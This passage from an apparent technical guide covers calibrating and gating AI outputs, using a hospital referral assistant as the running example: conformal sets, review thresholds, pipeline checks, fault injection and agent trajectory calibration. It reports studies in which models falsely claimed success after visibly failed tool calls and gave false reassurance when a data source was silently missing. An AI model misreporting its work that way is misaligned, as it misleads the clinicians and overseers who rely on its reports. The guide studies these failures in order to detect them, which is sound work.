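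Very low error targets need both a strong signal and a lot of evidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, aimed for an error rate of 1.5% on competition maths. They declared 23 rules in advance, built from checks such as solving the problem again and comparing the answers. With 95% confidence and a correction for 23 rules, even a rule that makes no errors must accept at least 406 answers to pass. The chosen rules accepted 76% of answers on average and kept errors below 1.5% on held-out answers in all 15 tests, while the models' own confidence never met any of the targets. But the bounds assume independent answers, and these came from five related models attempting the same 500 problems. Counting each problem only once widened the bounds.

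### Conformal prediction step by step

Suppose the hospital wants conformal sets that contain the right mark for 90% of letters (a set coverage of 90%). It has 99 marked letters that it has not used for fitting.

1. For each of the 99 letters, subtract the probability that the assistant gave to the right mark from 1. A high score means that the assistant considered the right mark unlikely.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.72.
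3. For a new letter, keep every mark that has a score of 0.72 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.28.

If the assistant gives a new letter 0.65 for "urgent" and 0.35 for "routine", both marks stay in the set and the letter goes to review. If it gives 0.80 and 0.20, only "urgent" stays and the letter proceeds.

The threshold is the 90th score because the new letter brings the total to 100. If nothing distinguishes the new letter from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, for n letters plus the new one and a tolerated error rate of ε, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that this works for any model and any distribution of data. A poor model also reaches 90%, but it produces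 more sets that contain both marks.

The 90% is an average over all the samples of 99 letters that the hospital might have drawn. For any one sample, the true set coverage will usually be between about 85% and 94%. The 90% is also an average over patients, which *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) distinguishes from coverage within each class. The sets could therefore omit the correct label for most of the urgent letters, as happened with the faulty truck parts in Singh and colleagues' test. The same remedy, a separate cut-off for each class, requires enough marked letters of each kind.

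### Why single-mark sets are less accurate

The 90% doesn't apply to the letters that proceed without review, either. A set with both marks always contains the right one, so it can never count as an error, and the errors all fall on the remaining sets. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the error rate among single-answer sets:

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-answer sets.

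Suppose the assistant returned one mark for the 650 letters in its top two bands and both marks for the other 350. The sets would contain the right mark for 900 of the 1,000 letters, exactly the 90% target. But all 100 errors would be among the 650 single marks, so 15.4% of those marks would be wrong. If only 20% of letters got a single mark at the same coverage, half of those marks would be wrong. Empty sets can't occur in the worked example because one of the two marks always has a probability of at least 0.5. Without empty sets, at least 10% of single marks are wrong when coverage is exactly 90%.

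The hospital can apply the formula to new letters without knowing their right marks. If 325 of 500 new letters get a single mark and none gets an empty set, about 500 × 0.10 = 50 of those 325 marks should be wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the formula for a system that learns the right answer after each case. With one fixed calibration set, the formula is only approximate, because the true set coverage may not be exactly 90%.

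With two possible marks, the conformal procedure amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.72. A hospital that wants to limit errors among accepted marks should instead choose its threshold using an upper bound on that error rate. Conformal sets are more useful when there are many possible answers. If the assistant had to choose among twelve clinics, a set of two would narrow a clinician's choice considerably. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how to produce single-answer sets more often, but its guarantee is still an average over all sets.

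### What exchangeability requires

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration letters and the new letters is equally probable. Roughly, if someone shuffled the two sets together, nobody could tell which letters were new. A new letter template or a new children's clinic breaks the assumption, and so does adding extra letters about rare conditions to the calibration set. The assistant must also stay the same, because a new model version will score the same letters differently. The upper bounds require all of these conditions, and the cases must also be independent.

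Balaji tested what happens when the assumption fails by applying thresholds set on school maths to six other tasks, including science questions and logic puzzles. Across 72 combinations of model, task and confidence signal, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 where the model's overall error rate on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. Typically, accepted answers were wrong almost as often as all answers, so the threshold did very little to reduce the error rate.

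A change in how the system uses its scores can have a similar effect. In another of Balaji's tests, the system wrote up to 32 answers to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, but its threshold had been set using single answers. The error rate among accepted answers rose to as much as 1.5 times the target, because picking the highest score also favours answers whose scores are too high. If the referral assistant starts to draft several marks and keep the most confident, the hospital needs to reset the threshold using letters handled the same way.

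### READY: testing the system together with its reviewers

The bounds above cover only the cases that the gate accepts. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that also counts the cases sent to people. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, tested it on 16 AI systems with 750 clinical-audit cases each. In one kind of case, the system must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard and answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", with a stated confidence.

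READY defines reliability as the share of all cases that end with the right answer:

reliability = coverage × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers.

The referral assistant's top band contains 40% of its marks, and 90% of those are right. If the hospital accepted these and sent the rest to reviewers who are right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would be 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.93. A target for overall accuracy is different from the hospital's limit on errors among accepted marks, because good reviewers can raise overall accuracy while a tenth of the accepted marks are still wrong.

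The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the confidence threshold that required the least review while exceeding the target by at least five points, so a target of 76% required a result of at least 81%. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the second half, calculated a 95% lower bound on the accuracy of the accepted cases, and put that bound into the formula. A system qualified only if the result was at least 76%.

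| System | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

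Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the first half, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

GLM-5.2's result shows why the second half matters. Its estimated reliability was just above the target, but the lower bound was well below it. Over a range of targets, 95% of the frozen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on the first half. It used only five confidence values, and no threshold short of full review reached 81%. Coarse confidence values also make comparisons between models at a single target unreliable. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and ranked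 its answers better, but it needed review of 61.9% of its answers, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold far overshot the target.

No clinician reviewed any of the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, whichever cases the system sent. That is why Gemini's figures are exactly 90%, and why no system in the study could exceed that. The assumption also affects the headline comparison:

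| Assumed reviewer success | Review needed with Sonnet 5 | Review needed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

With perfect reviewers, the two systems are practically equal. The researchers also calculated how good reviewers must be for each frozen threshold to qualify, and got 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. These break-even figures are more useful to a hospital than the 90% because it can compare them with its own reviewers' record on the cases its gate rejects. That record can change with the threshold, which determines the cases reviewers see.

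The review rate also depends on how success is defined. In 21.9% of runs, the system made a serious procedural error, sometimes while still reaching the right answer. Counting those runs as failures gave Sonnet 5 a review rate of 41.6% and GPT-5.4 a rate of 46.9%, which halved the original gap between them. Several of the 16 systems now have successors, so the ranking is already dated. The 76% target is also far too low for referrals. At the threshold that met this target, about 16% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were wrong, more than three times the hospital's limit.

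## Adding checks along the pipeline

A referral can go wrong before the model starts to write, and the confidence in the final mark often won't reveal it. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, examined 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs with a fault in some stage before the model wrote its answer. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs, and 202 of those still ended in a right answer. Language models judged which stages were faulty, so the fault figures are approximate, but a hospital that inspects only the final marks will miss many faults.

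### One referral, six checks

Suppose a doctor writes a letter about a 58-year-old who is tired and has "lost some weight since the last visit". The case and its figures are invented. The letter goes through six checks before it gets a mark.

| Check | What the pipeline records | If the check fails | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Missing or ambiguous details, patient numbers found | Ask the doctor | A call, and perhaps days of delay |
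| Documents | Guideline version and status, facts in the letter that it doesn't cover | Search again, then escalate to a specialist | A second search, or a specialist's time |
| Lookup | Patient number and date on the results, and whether the lookup worked | Retry once, then abstain until someone corrects the record | A few seconds, or a delay while staff check |
| Conflict | Both statements, with their sources and dates | Apply an agreed rule, or escalate | A review |
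| Claims | The passage that supports each reason, if there is one | Redraft once, then escalate | A model call, or a review |
| Gate | Corrected confidence and the result of every other check | Escalate to a clinician | A review |

The letter fails the first check because it gives no date for the last visit. Xia and colleagues give two reasons for a system to stop and ask for help: several next steps are plausible, or the input to the next step is incomplete, as it is here. The case may be urgent, so a clinician should take a quick look while the hospital waits for the doctor's reply. A false alarm here therefore takes more work than a review alone, so the input check should ask only for details that could change the mark.

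By the earlier cost rule, a check that sends letters to a clinician is worthwhile if more than 4/25, or 16%, of the letters it stops would otherwise have gone through with a wrong mark. The document check can be far more sensitive because repeating a search takes almost no resources.

Checks can also do something that recalibration can't. The assistant's top band holds 360 right marks and 40 wrong ones, all with the same confidence. Suppose that the checks stop 24 of the wrong marks and 18 of the right ones. The gate then accepts 358 marks, of which 16 are wrong, and the error rate falls from 10% to 4.5%. The 42 extra reviews cost 168 units and prevent errors worth 600. (The hospital still couldn't claim to meet its 5% limit, because the upper bound on that error rate is nearly 7%.)

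However, false alarms add up across checks. If each of six checks independently stops 3% of good letters by mistake, together they stop 17%, more than half of the 30% that the hospital can review. Naveed and colleagues saw this with their tool RAGLog, which checks five stages, costs about half a cent per run and takes about five seconds. With its default model, the false-alarm rate at each stage was between 0.3% and 8.1%, but RAGLog raised at least one alarm on 13.6% of fault-free runs. It raised an alarm on 84% of faulty runs. A hospital should set a false-alarm limit for the whole pipeline and divide it among the checks, giving a smaller share to those whose false alarms do the most harm.

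### Coverage and age of the guideline

The doctor replies that the last visit was six weeks ago, and the retrieval component fetches a guideline on weight loss. The guideline matches the letter's wording well but covers only patients under 40. A similarity score would not reflect the age limit. A better check lists the facts that matter (weight loss over six weeks, tiredness, age 58) and looks for each in the retrieved text.

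Missing evidence is one of the more harmful faults. When Naveed and colleagues removed the passages needed to answer a question, the pipeline gave a wrong answer in 49 of the 50 runs where the judges confirmed a retrieval fault. RAGLog's retrieval check caught 87% of naturally occurring faults and wrongly flagged 6% of sound retrievals.

The assistant can also test whether its mark depends on how one search happened to turn out. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) take a finished run and change a random step. The system rewords the search, treats what it has found as unhelpful and searches again, or checks its answer against the question, then completes the run from that point. The confidence is the share of altered runs that reach the original answer. Across five systems and three sets of questions, the method had an average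 AUROC of 82%, more than 5% better than earlier methods, and about three altered runs did as well as ten ordinary samples. For a referral, three more runs are worth doing when the coverage check is doubtful, but not for every letter. The method can't detect that a guideline has been withdrawn if every search finds it.

The pipeline should check separately whether a guideline is out of date, because guidelines can become outdated in the years between revisions, as *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out. Printing the date at the top of the text and relying on the model to take it into account is a weak defence. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that models' answers change only modestly when a document's date changes, but sharply when the text states the limit of its validity. The pipeline should therefore keep a register of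 current guidelines and reject any document that isn't on it. If a clinician has a reason to let the assistant use an old version, the text should open with a line such as "withdrawn on 1 March 2026; do not apply to later referrals". The register check simply compares version numbers, so it raises false alarms only when the register is out of date.

### Lookups that fail without an error

Next, the assistant looks up the patient's blood results. The lookup can fail with an error message or return a wrong result that looks normal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models that have since been superseded, and broke a tool in most of the trials. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials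 with no injected fault, so the 58.8% overstates how well they spotted wrong values. Adding a line to the prompt asking them to check each result didn't help. Ordinary code therefore needs to check the patient number and date on each blood result.

A source can also be missing altogether, without any error message. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, measured the effect of a missing source in October 2026 using Stormwise, an assistant that advises people how to prepare for bad weather. The study replayed 117 cases: 69 with a real alert from the US National Weather Service, 32 in US locations with no alert, and 16 in places that the service doesn't cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers. An answer counted as "false reassurance" if it described calm conditions, or no threat, while an alert was active.

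| Version | False reassurance | Any alarm with no alert | "Moderate" or worse with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production prompt, alerts supplied | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral prompt, alerts supplied | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Neutral prompt, alerts hidden | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| Alerts hidden, model told to disclose this | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% | 46.9% |

The production version has 66 answers because three of its calls failed. The rise from 37.7% to 44.9% could be chance, but the instruction to disclose the blind spot didn't solve the problem, since only 12 of the 69 answers mentioned the blind spot.

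The false alarms are just as relevant to a hospital. With the neutral prompt, the model raised an alarm in 28 of the 32 quiet cases despite having the real alert data, although nearly all of these alarms were minor. The production prompt included a sentence telling the model that, if there were no alerts, it should say so briefly and not invent urgency. Adding that sentence to the neutral prompt cut false alarms from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing it from the production prompt hardly changed the rate, so other parts of that prompt were also preventing false alarms. Anyone who connects a new source should specify what the model must do when the source returns nothing.

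The labels are the weakest part of the study. Fadurudeen first tried an automatic search for reassuring phrases, which suggested that the disclosure instruction had cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%. Hand labels showed no reduction, and the search had found only 4 of the 57 real cases. But the person who built the assistant did all the hand labelling. A first pass put false reassurance at 9.1% for the production version, and the figure fell to zero after Fadurudeen wrote a more detailed scheme that separated denying a hazard from playing it down. The new scheme moved some other answers in the opposite direction, and the contrast between 0 and 26 cases is large, so the benefit of supplying the alerts is probably real, though the exact zero is less reliable. The study also covers five days in October and includes no alerts of the most severe grade.

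For the referral, the record must have separate entries for "no results on file" and "results not checked". If both reach the model as an empty field, it may write "blood tests unremarkable" about results it never received. The lookup should also reject dummy data, because hospital databases contain test patients. An early version of the weather data had a similar problem. It contained ten tsunami warnings, all of them test broadcasts from the weather service, and the production software still doesn't filter these out.

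When a model can see that a tool has failed, the format of its report greatly affects how often it falsely claims success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of answers. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8%. These results are consistent with the weather study, because the model there saw no failure to report. But every tool in the test had failed, so the test doesn't show how often the four fields would lead a model to report a problem when the result was sound.

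### Conflicting sources and unsupported reasons

The letter includes a normal blood count from March, and the lookup returns a low count from last week. The two results don't conflict, because blood counts change. A check that flags every difference between two numbers would send a large share of letters to review unnecessarily.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, sets stricter conditions for one observation to refute another. The refuting observation must come from a source with at least as much authority, concern the same patient and period, be independent of the disputed information, and be enough to establish the contradiction. Two laboratory reports with different counts from the same blood sample would meet these conditions, but a letter repeating a figure from the first report wouldn't, because it isn't independent of that report.

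The model shouldn't settle a real conflict by itself. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, models can err by relying on outdated knowledge from training or by following a flawed document. The hospital can set rules for the common cases, such as preferring the laboratory's corrected report to its original one, and send the rest to a clinician with both statements side by side.

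The verifier then checks each reason for the mark against the letter, the results and the guideline. For this patient, the model has written "routine" and given three reasons, one of which is that the weight loss was intentional. The record should name that reason and show that no passage in the sources supports it. False alarms are common at this stage, so one automatic redraft is sensible before a review. RAGLog caught 75% of faulty answers but also flagged 8.1% of sound ones.

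### What each signal has to carry

By now the pipeline has produced half a dozen signals about one letter, and the gate has to interpret them correctly. Xia and colleagues describe a signal in context as

u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩.

Here s is the signal, such as a score or a warning. The object o is what the uncertainty is about: something the system has produced or fetched, an input it needs, or the conditions it operates under. The role d is what the signal is used for: diagnosing a problem, controlling the current run, adapting later runs, informing a person or supporting an audit. The place r is where the signal is available: inside the model, in the system's stored data, on a person's screen or in a lasting record. Finally, a is the actor whose uncertainty the signal expresses, and c is the actor who uses it.

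An engineer can turn this into a record that components pass to each other. The record for the guideline that covers only patients under 40 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal (s) | Coverage 0.33: one of three relevant facts found |
| Object (o) | Weight-loss guideline, version 7, as retrieved for this letter |
| Role (d) | Control: below 1, search again once, then escalate |
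| Place (r) | Case file, readable by the verifier and the gate |
| Whose uncertainty (a) | Retrieval component |
| For whom (c) | Gate |
| How measured | Text search for each fact, tested on 200 old letters |
| Not valid for | Comparison with the 0.84 confidence cut-off |

The last two rows aren't part of the formula, but Xia and colleagues ask that signals keep their scope and origin when another component reuses them.

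Several fields change if the second search also fails. For the clinician, "No guideline found for weight loss at this age" would be more useful than "0.33", because the uncertainty is now about whether anyone can decide yet, not the quality of one document. If this happens thirty times in a month, an auditor needs an entry about a gap in the hospital's guidelines. Each version should be a new record with its own object and role, linked to the old one.

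Xia and colleagues name three ways in which a signal can lose its meaning between components, and all of them could affect this letter.

Semantic drift changes what the number means. Suppose a display component rescales the results of every search so that the best document always gets 1. The coverage of 0.33 becomes 1.00, which now means "the best document found" rather than "covers the letter", but the gate treats it as perfect coverage.

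Object drift occurs when a score for one claim is used as the score for another. Suppose the model drops the invented reason, and the verifier gives 0.95 to the statement that the remaining reasons agree with the retrieved guideline. If the gate treats this as a 95% chance that the mark is right, it approves a mark for a 58-year-old partly on the basis of a guideline for younger patients.

Role mismatch occurs when someone uses a sound number for a purpose it can't support. The assistant's uncorrected confidence is good enough for sorting the review queue, because marks at 0.95 are right more often than marks at 0.85. But if someone applies the 0.84 cut-off to the same scores, the gate accepts the 250 marks at 0.85, and 60 of them are wrong.

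Software can catch many of these errors if the gate rejects every record whose object or role isn't on its list, just as it would reject a blood result without a patient number. It can't catch a record where somebody entered the wrong object or role from the list, so engineers have to review these entries whenever they connect a new component.

### Combining the signals at the gate

Once every signal is properly labelled, a system could merge them into one probability. In August 2026, Saka, who works at the legal-AI company JudicialMind, tested this idea in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, using 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court had found at least one violation in half of the cases and none in the other half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of each case and estimated the overall probability that the Court had found a violation. They also scored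 each paragraph separately, and Saka then combined the paragraph scores using several formulas.

Fusion didn't improve discrimination. For Opus, AUROC was 0.830 for the overall probability and 0.816 for the fused score. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.851 to 0.783. Fusion also made calibration much worse. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.158 to 0.457 for Opus and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5. A plain average of the paragraph scores gave an ECE of 0.160 for Opus and 0.125 for GPT-5.5.

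Saka blames a mismatch of priors. One of the formulas starts from the share of violations in the training data, b = 0.898, which means odds of 8.8 to 1. It treats every paragraph as independent evidence:

odds of a violation = prior odds × product over paragraphs of (paragraph odds / prior odds).

Dividing by the prior odds is correct only if each paragraph score already includes the 89.8% prior. A score of 0.70 would then be evidence against a violation, because it is below the prior. But the models hadn't learned the prior from this training data, and a score of 0.70 apparently meant that a paragraph leaned towards a violation. The formula divides the score's odds of 2.33 by the prior odds of 8.8 and gets 0.27, which counts as evidence against a violation.

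In a case Saka works through, the nine paragraphs scored between 0.56 and 0.97, averaging 0.79. The formula returned 0.12, although the Court had found a violation. The paper says the prior pulls results towards the more common outcome, but this formula pulls them the other way, as it did in this case. Changing the prior alone wouldn't fix the method. With even prior odds, the same scores would give odds of about 5 million to 1, because the formula treats nine paragraphs telling one story as independent evidence. Assuming independence also causes problems when engineers multiply confidence across an agent's steps.

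The referral assistant could make the opposite mistake. One letter in twenty is urgent, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. Suppose the model scores three findings at 0.3 each for "urgent", meaning that they look mostly harmless. Because 0.3 is six times the usual rate, the formula counts each score as evidence of urgency and returns a 97% probability that the letter is urgent.

Saka's results for selective automation are better, but they need careful interpretation. With fusion, the Opus system sent 87% of its would-be errors to review, compared with 69% without it, but it also automated only 21.5% of cases, compared with 50.6%. Dividing the share of all cases that were both automated and wrong by the share automated gives an error rate among automated cases of about 22% with fusion and 14% without, so fusion reduced the number of automated errors only by automating fewer cases.

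Setting the threshold properly did help. Saka removed one fusion rule that was barely better than chance, recalibrated the scores and chose a separate threshold for each outcome using an upper bound on the error rate. On 1,000 cases, this system automated 14% with 96.8% accuracy. The untuned version automated 29% with 85.9% accuracy, which is worse than the 89.8% achieved by answering "violation" every time. The language models had scored only the 200-case sample, so the 96.8% appears to come from a simple word-frequency model applied to the paragraphs. For the rarer "no violation" outcome, the error rate exceeded its limit in 46% of random splits of the data. A hospital would have the same shortage of cases when setting a threshold for urgent letters.

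The safest gate for the referral assistant is therefore a simple rule that accepts a mark only if every required check has passed and the corrected confidence is above 0.84. A missing record counts as a failed check, so a component crash can't cause a letter to be approved. If the gate stops too many good letters, an engineer can use letters with known marks to fit a small statistical model that predicts wrong marks from the check results. That model needs the same testing and recalibration as any other confidence score.

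### Breaking the pipeline on purpose

Ordinary letters rarely trigger some of these checks, so the hospital has to introduce faults to test them. A tester starts with old letters that the unmodified assistant marks correctly without raising an alarm, then introduces one fault into each letter's run and lets the rest of the pipeline continue normally.

| Fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| Delete the date of the last visit | Input check asks the doctor |
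| Remove the right guideline from the search results | Document check searches again, then escalates to a specialist |
| Substitute the withdrawn version | Document check refuses it, however well it matches |
| Add a second laboratory report that contradicts the first | Conflict check shows both to a clinician |
| Make the blood-result lookup time out | Lookup check retries, records "not checked" and withholds the mark |
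| Return another patient's results | Lookup check rejects the patient number |
| Insert an invented reason into the draft | Verifier names that reason |
| Delete the verifier's record | Gate refuses the mark |
| Change nothing | No check fires |

A test passes only if the right check fires and the gate withholds the mark until someone has resolved the fault. If the assistant uses a withdrawn guideline and the letter goes to a clinician only because confidence was low, the patient may be safe, but nobody has told the clinician that the guideline is out of date.

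Checking only the final answer can miss most faults earlier in the pipeline. Naveed and colleagues misspelled the key name in 74 searches. The judges confirmed the fault every time, yet the pipeline gave only three wrong answers. Those runs provide little evidence of what would happen with a name that closely resembles another, such as the names of two drugs that differ by one letter.

The tester also needs to confirm that the fault occurred. In Kraishan's study, the fault that removed a tool took effect in only 71% of its trials, because in the others the model never called that tool. Counting those runs as successes would have overstated the models' performance. Before the trials, Kraishan ran a self-test to confirm that clean runs contained no injected fault, that each fault occurred exactly once, and that a corrupted value kept its normal type. A hospital should run the same self-test,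 since a test that fails to inject its faults can produce the same results as a pipeline that handles every fault correctly.

The order of events also matters when judging whether a check failed. He and colleagues write a "fault contract" for each test, which states the false information, the patient or record it concerns, and the evidence that would refute it. They then check when that evidence reached the agent. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and the refuting evidence appeared at some point, but it appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of them. The other 27 runs can't show that the agent ignored the evidence. In the referral test, if the second laboratory report arrives after the gate has accepted the mark, the conflict check hasn't failed. Fixing this means making the pipeline wait for the report rather than changing the check.

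Sixty letters per fault is a reasonable start. If a check catches the fault in all sixty, the hospital can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults like that one. The unchanged letters need at least as much attention, because a check that flags every letter would pass every line of the table except the one for unchanged letters.

Even a perfect result will probably overstate how well the checks work in use. Naveed and colleagues gave the same logs to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and asked it to find the faulty stages. Its F1 score was 0.80 for injected faults but 0.58 for naturally occurring ones. RAGLog's score also fell, from 0.84 to 0.73. A guideline that almost covers the patient is harder to spot than a wrong year in a search. The hospital should therefore turn each real failure it discovers into a new test, keeping the original letter, the documents as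 the assistant received them and the check that should have fired.

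## Tracking confidence when an agent takes many steps

So far the referral assistant has followed a fixed sequence of steps. The hospital could instead use an agent, in which the model uses the result of each action to choose the next. The agent might search the guidelines twice, look up the blood results, write to the family doctor and then book an appointment. The full sequence of actions and results in one run is called its trajectory. The hospital mostly wants to know whether the whole run will end well, preferably before it is over.

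### Why confidence in the steps doesn't add up

Lin and colleagues use a coin example to prove that calibrated confidence at each step isn't enough to determine how likely the whole run is to succeed. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a hidden fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. No formula that uses only the step confidences can be right in both cases, because the confidences are the same in both.

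Suppose a run needs three steps to succeed, and each succeeds 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the run succeeds 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. If the steps always fail together because of a shared cause, such as a misread patient number, 90% of runs succeed. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, each step fails in a different 10% of runs, so 70% succeed.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

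p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each have a 0.9 probability of being correct, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the probability that both are correct is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855. With three or more steps, even knowing every pairwise correlation isn't enough to calculate the probability that all of them are correct.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a run succeeds only if every step does, so they don't account for an agent repairing its errors. If an agent notices it has the wrong patient's results and fetches the right ones, its runs may succeed more often than its individual steps do.

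Multiplying the probabilities for each step gives the probability that all the steps succeed, provided each one assumes that every earlier step succeeded. But an agent often can't tell whether its earlier steps succeeded. Engineers could instead count a step as right only if the task can still succeed after it, but then judging a single step is as hard as forecasting the whole run.

The product of step confidences can be wrong in two opposite ways. Overconfidence compounds across steps and makes the product too high. If an agent states 98% confidence at every step but is right 95% of the time, the product after 20 independent steps is 67%, while the true figure is 36%. Shared causes of failure make the product too low, because errors cluster in the same runs and leave more runs free of errors. Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence had the larger effect in chains of four maths or trivia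 questions, where a calibration error of 0.16–0.20 for single answers grew to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In a simulation of household tasks, clustering mattered much more. After 20 steps, the product of one agent's measured step accuracies was 49%, but 62% of its runs were free of errors. After 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

### Calibration at checkpoints

The agent can skip the multiplication and forecast the probability that the whole run will succeed at each checkpoint, which may be every step or every tenth step. Lin and colleagues call the forecasts calibrated if, for example, 70% of the runs with a forecast of 0.7 at a given checkpoint eventually succeed. This has to hold at each checkpoint separately.

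Their measure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), applies ordinary ECE to these forecasts. The tester pairs each forecast with the final outcome of its run, sorts the pairs into bands by forecast, and calculates

TC-ECE = Σ (share of pairs in the band) × |share of those pairs whose run succeeded − mean forecast in the band|.

The hospital needs to know only how each run ended, not whether each step was right. A run with 40 checkpoints contributes 40 forecast-outcome pairs, but they all share one outcome, so the margin of error has to come from resampling whole runs rather than single checkpoints. Any rule that stops runs when the forecast is low must be off during the test, because the hospital can't observe how a stopped run would have ended.

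TC-ECE is weaker than the definition because it pools the checkpoints, so errors at different steps can cancel. Suppose 100 runs have a forecast of 0.6 at step 2 and 80% of them succeed, while another 100 have the same forecast at step 40 and 40% succeed. Together, 60% succeed and the TC-ECE is zero, although the forecasts are off by 20 points at both steps. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap (the mean forecast minus the success rate) at each stage of the run.

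They tested four models on two kinds of task. In HotpotQA, an agent had up to six steps to search for articles and answer a question that required facts from more than one. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, it had up to 50 steps for chores such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. At every step, the agent stated how confident it was in the current action and how likely the run was to succeed. The gaps below are for the estimated likelihood that the run would succeed, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

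| Model | Task | Runs that succeeded | Pooled TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four were badly overconfident late in the run. Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 checkpoints, but the others are reliable. The overconfidence is probably partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 are failing, and the agent doesn't lower its forecast to match. Qwen2.5's pooled score of 0.125 looks tolerable only because it averages early underconfidence with late overconfidence. Recalibrating on all the checkpoints together cut that score to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

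Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a simple statistical model that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. On ALFWorld the step count did much better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5's forecast and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama's. An AUROC of 0.29 is worse than chance, so a supervisor would do better to ignore Llama's forecast than to trust it. The step count works there because the agent gets closer to the step limit on hard chores. The easiest type took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 and succeeded 14% of the time.

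On HotpotQA, where most runs take about three steps, the step count is a weak signal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecast ranked runs better than the count did, though its probabilities were much less accurate. For Qwen2.5, the two methods were too close to tell which was better. Gemini was the only frontier model in the study and did only the short task, so the 50-step results come from two small open-weight models. Counting steps takes almost no effort, so a hospital should require any more complex signal to outperform the count on the hospital's own runs.

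The agents stated their confidence in the current action and a forecast for the run, and these also need separate tests. On ALFWorld, the confidence was too low at all 50 steps, while the forecast was far too high near the end.

### What confidence halfway through can predict

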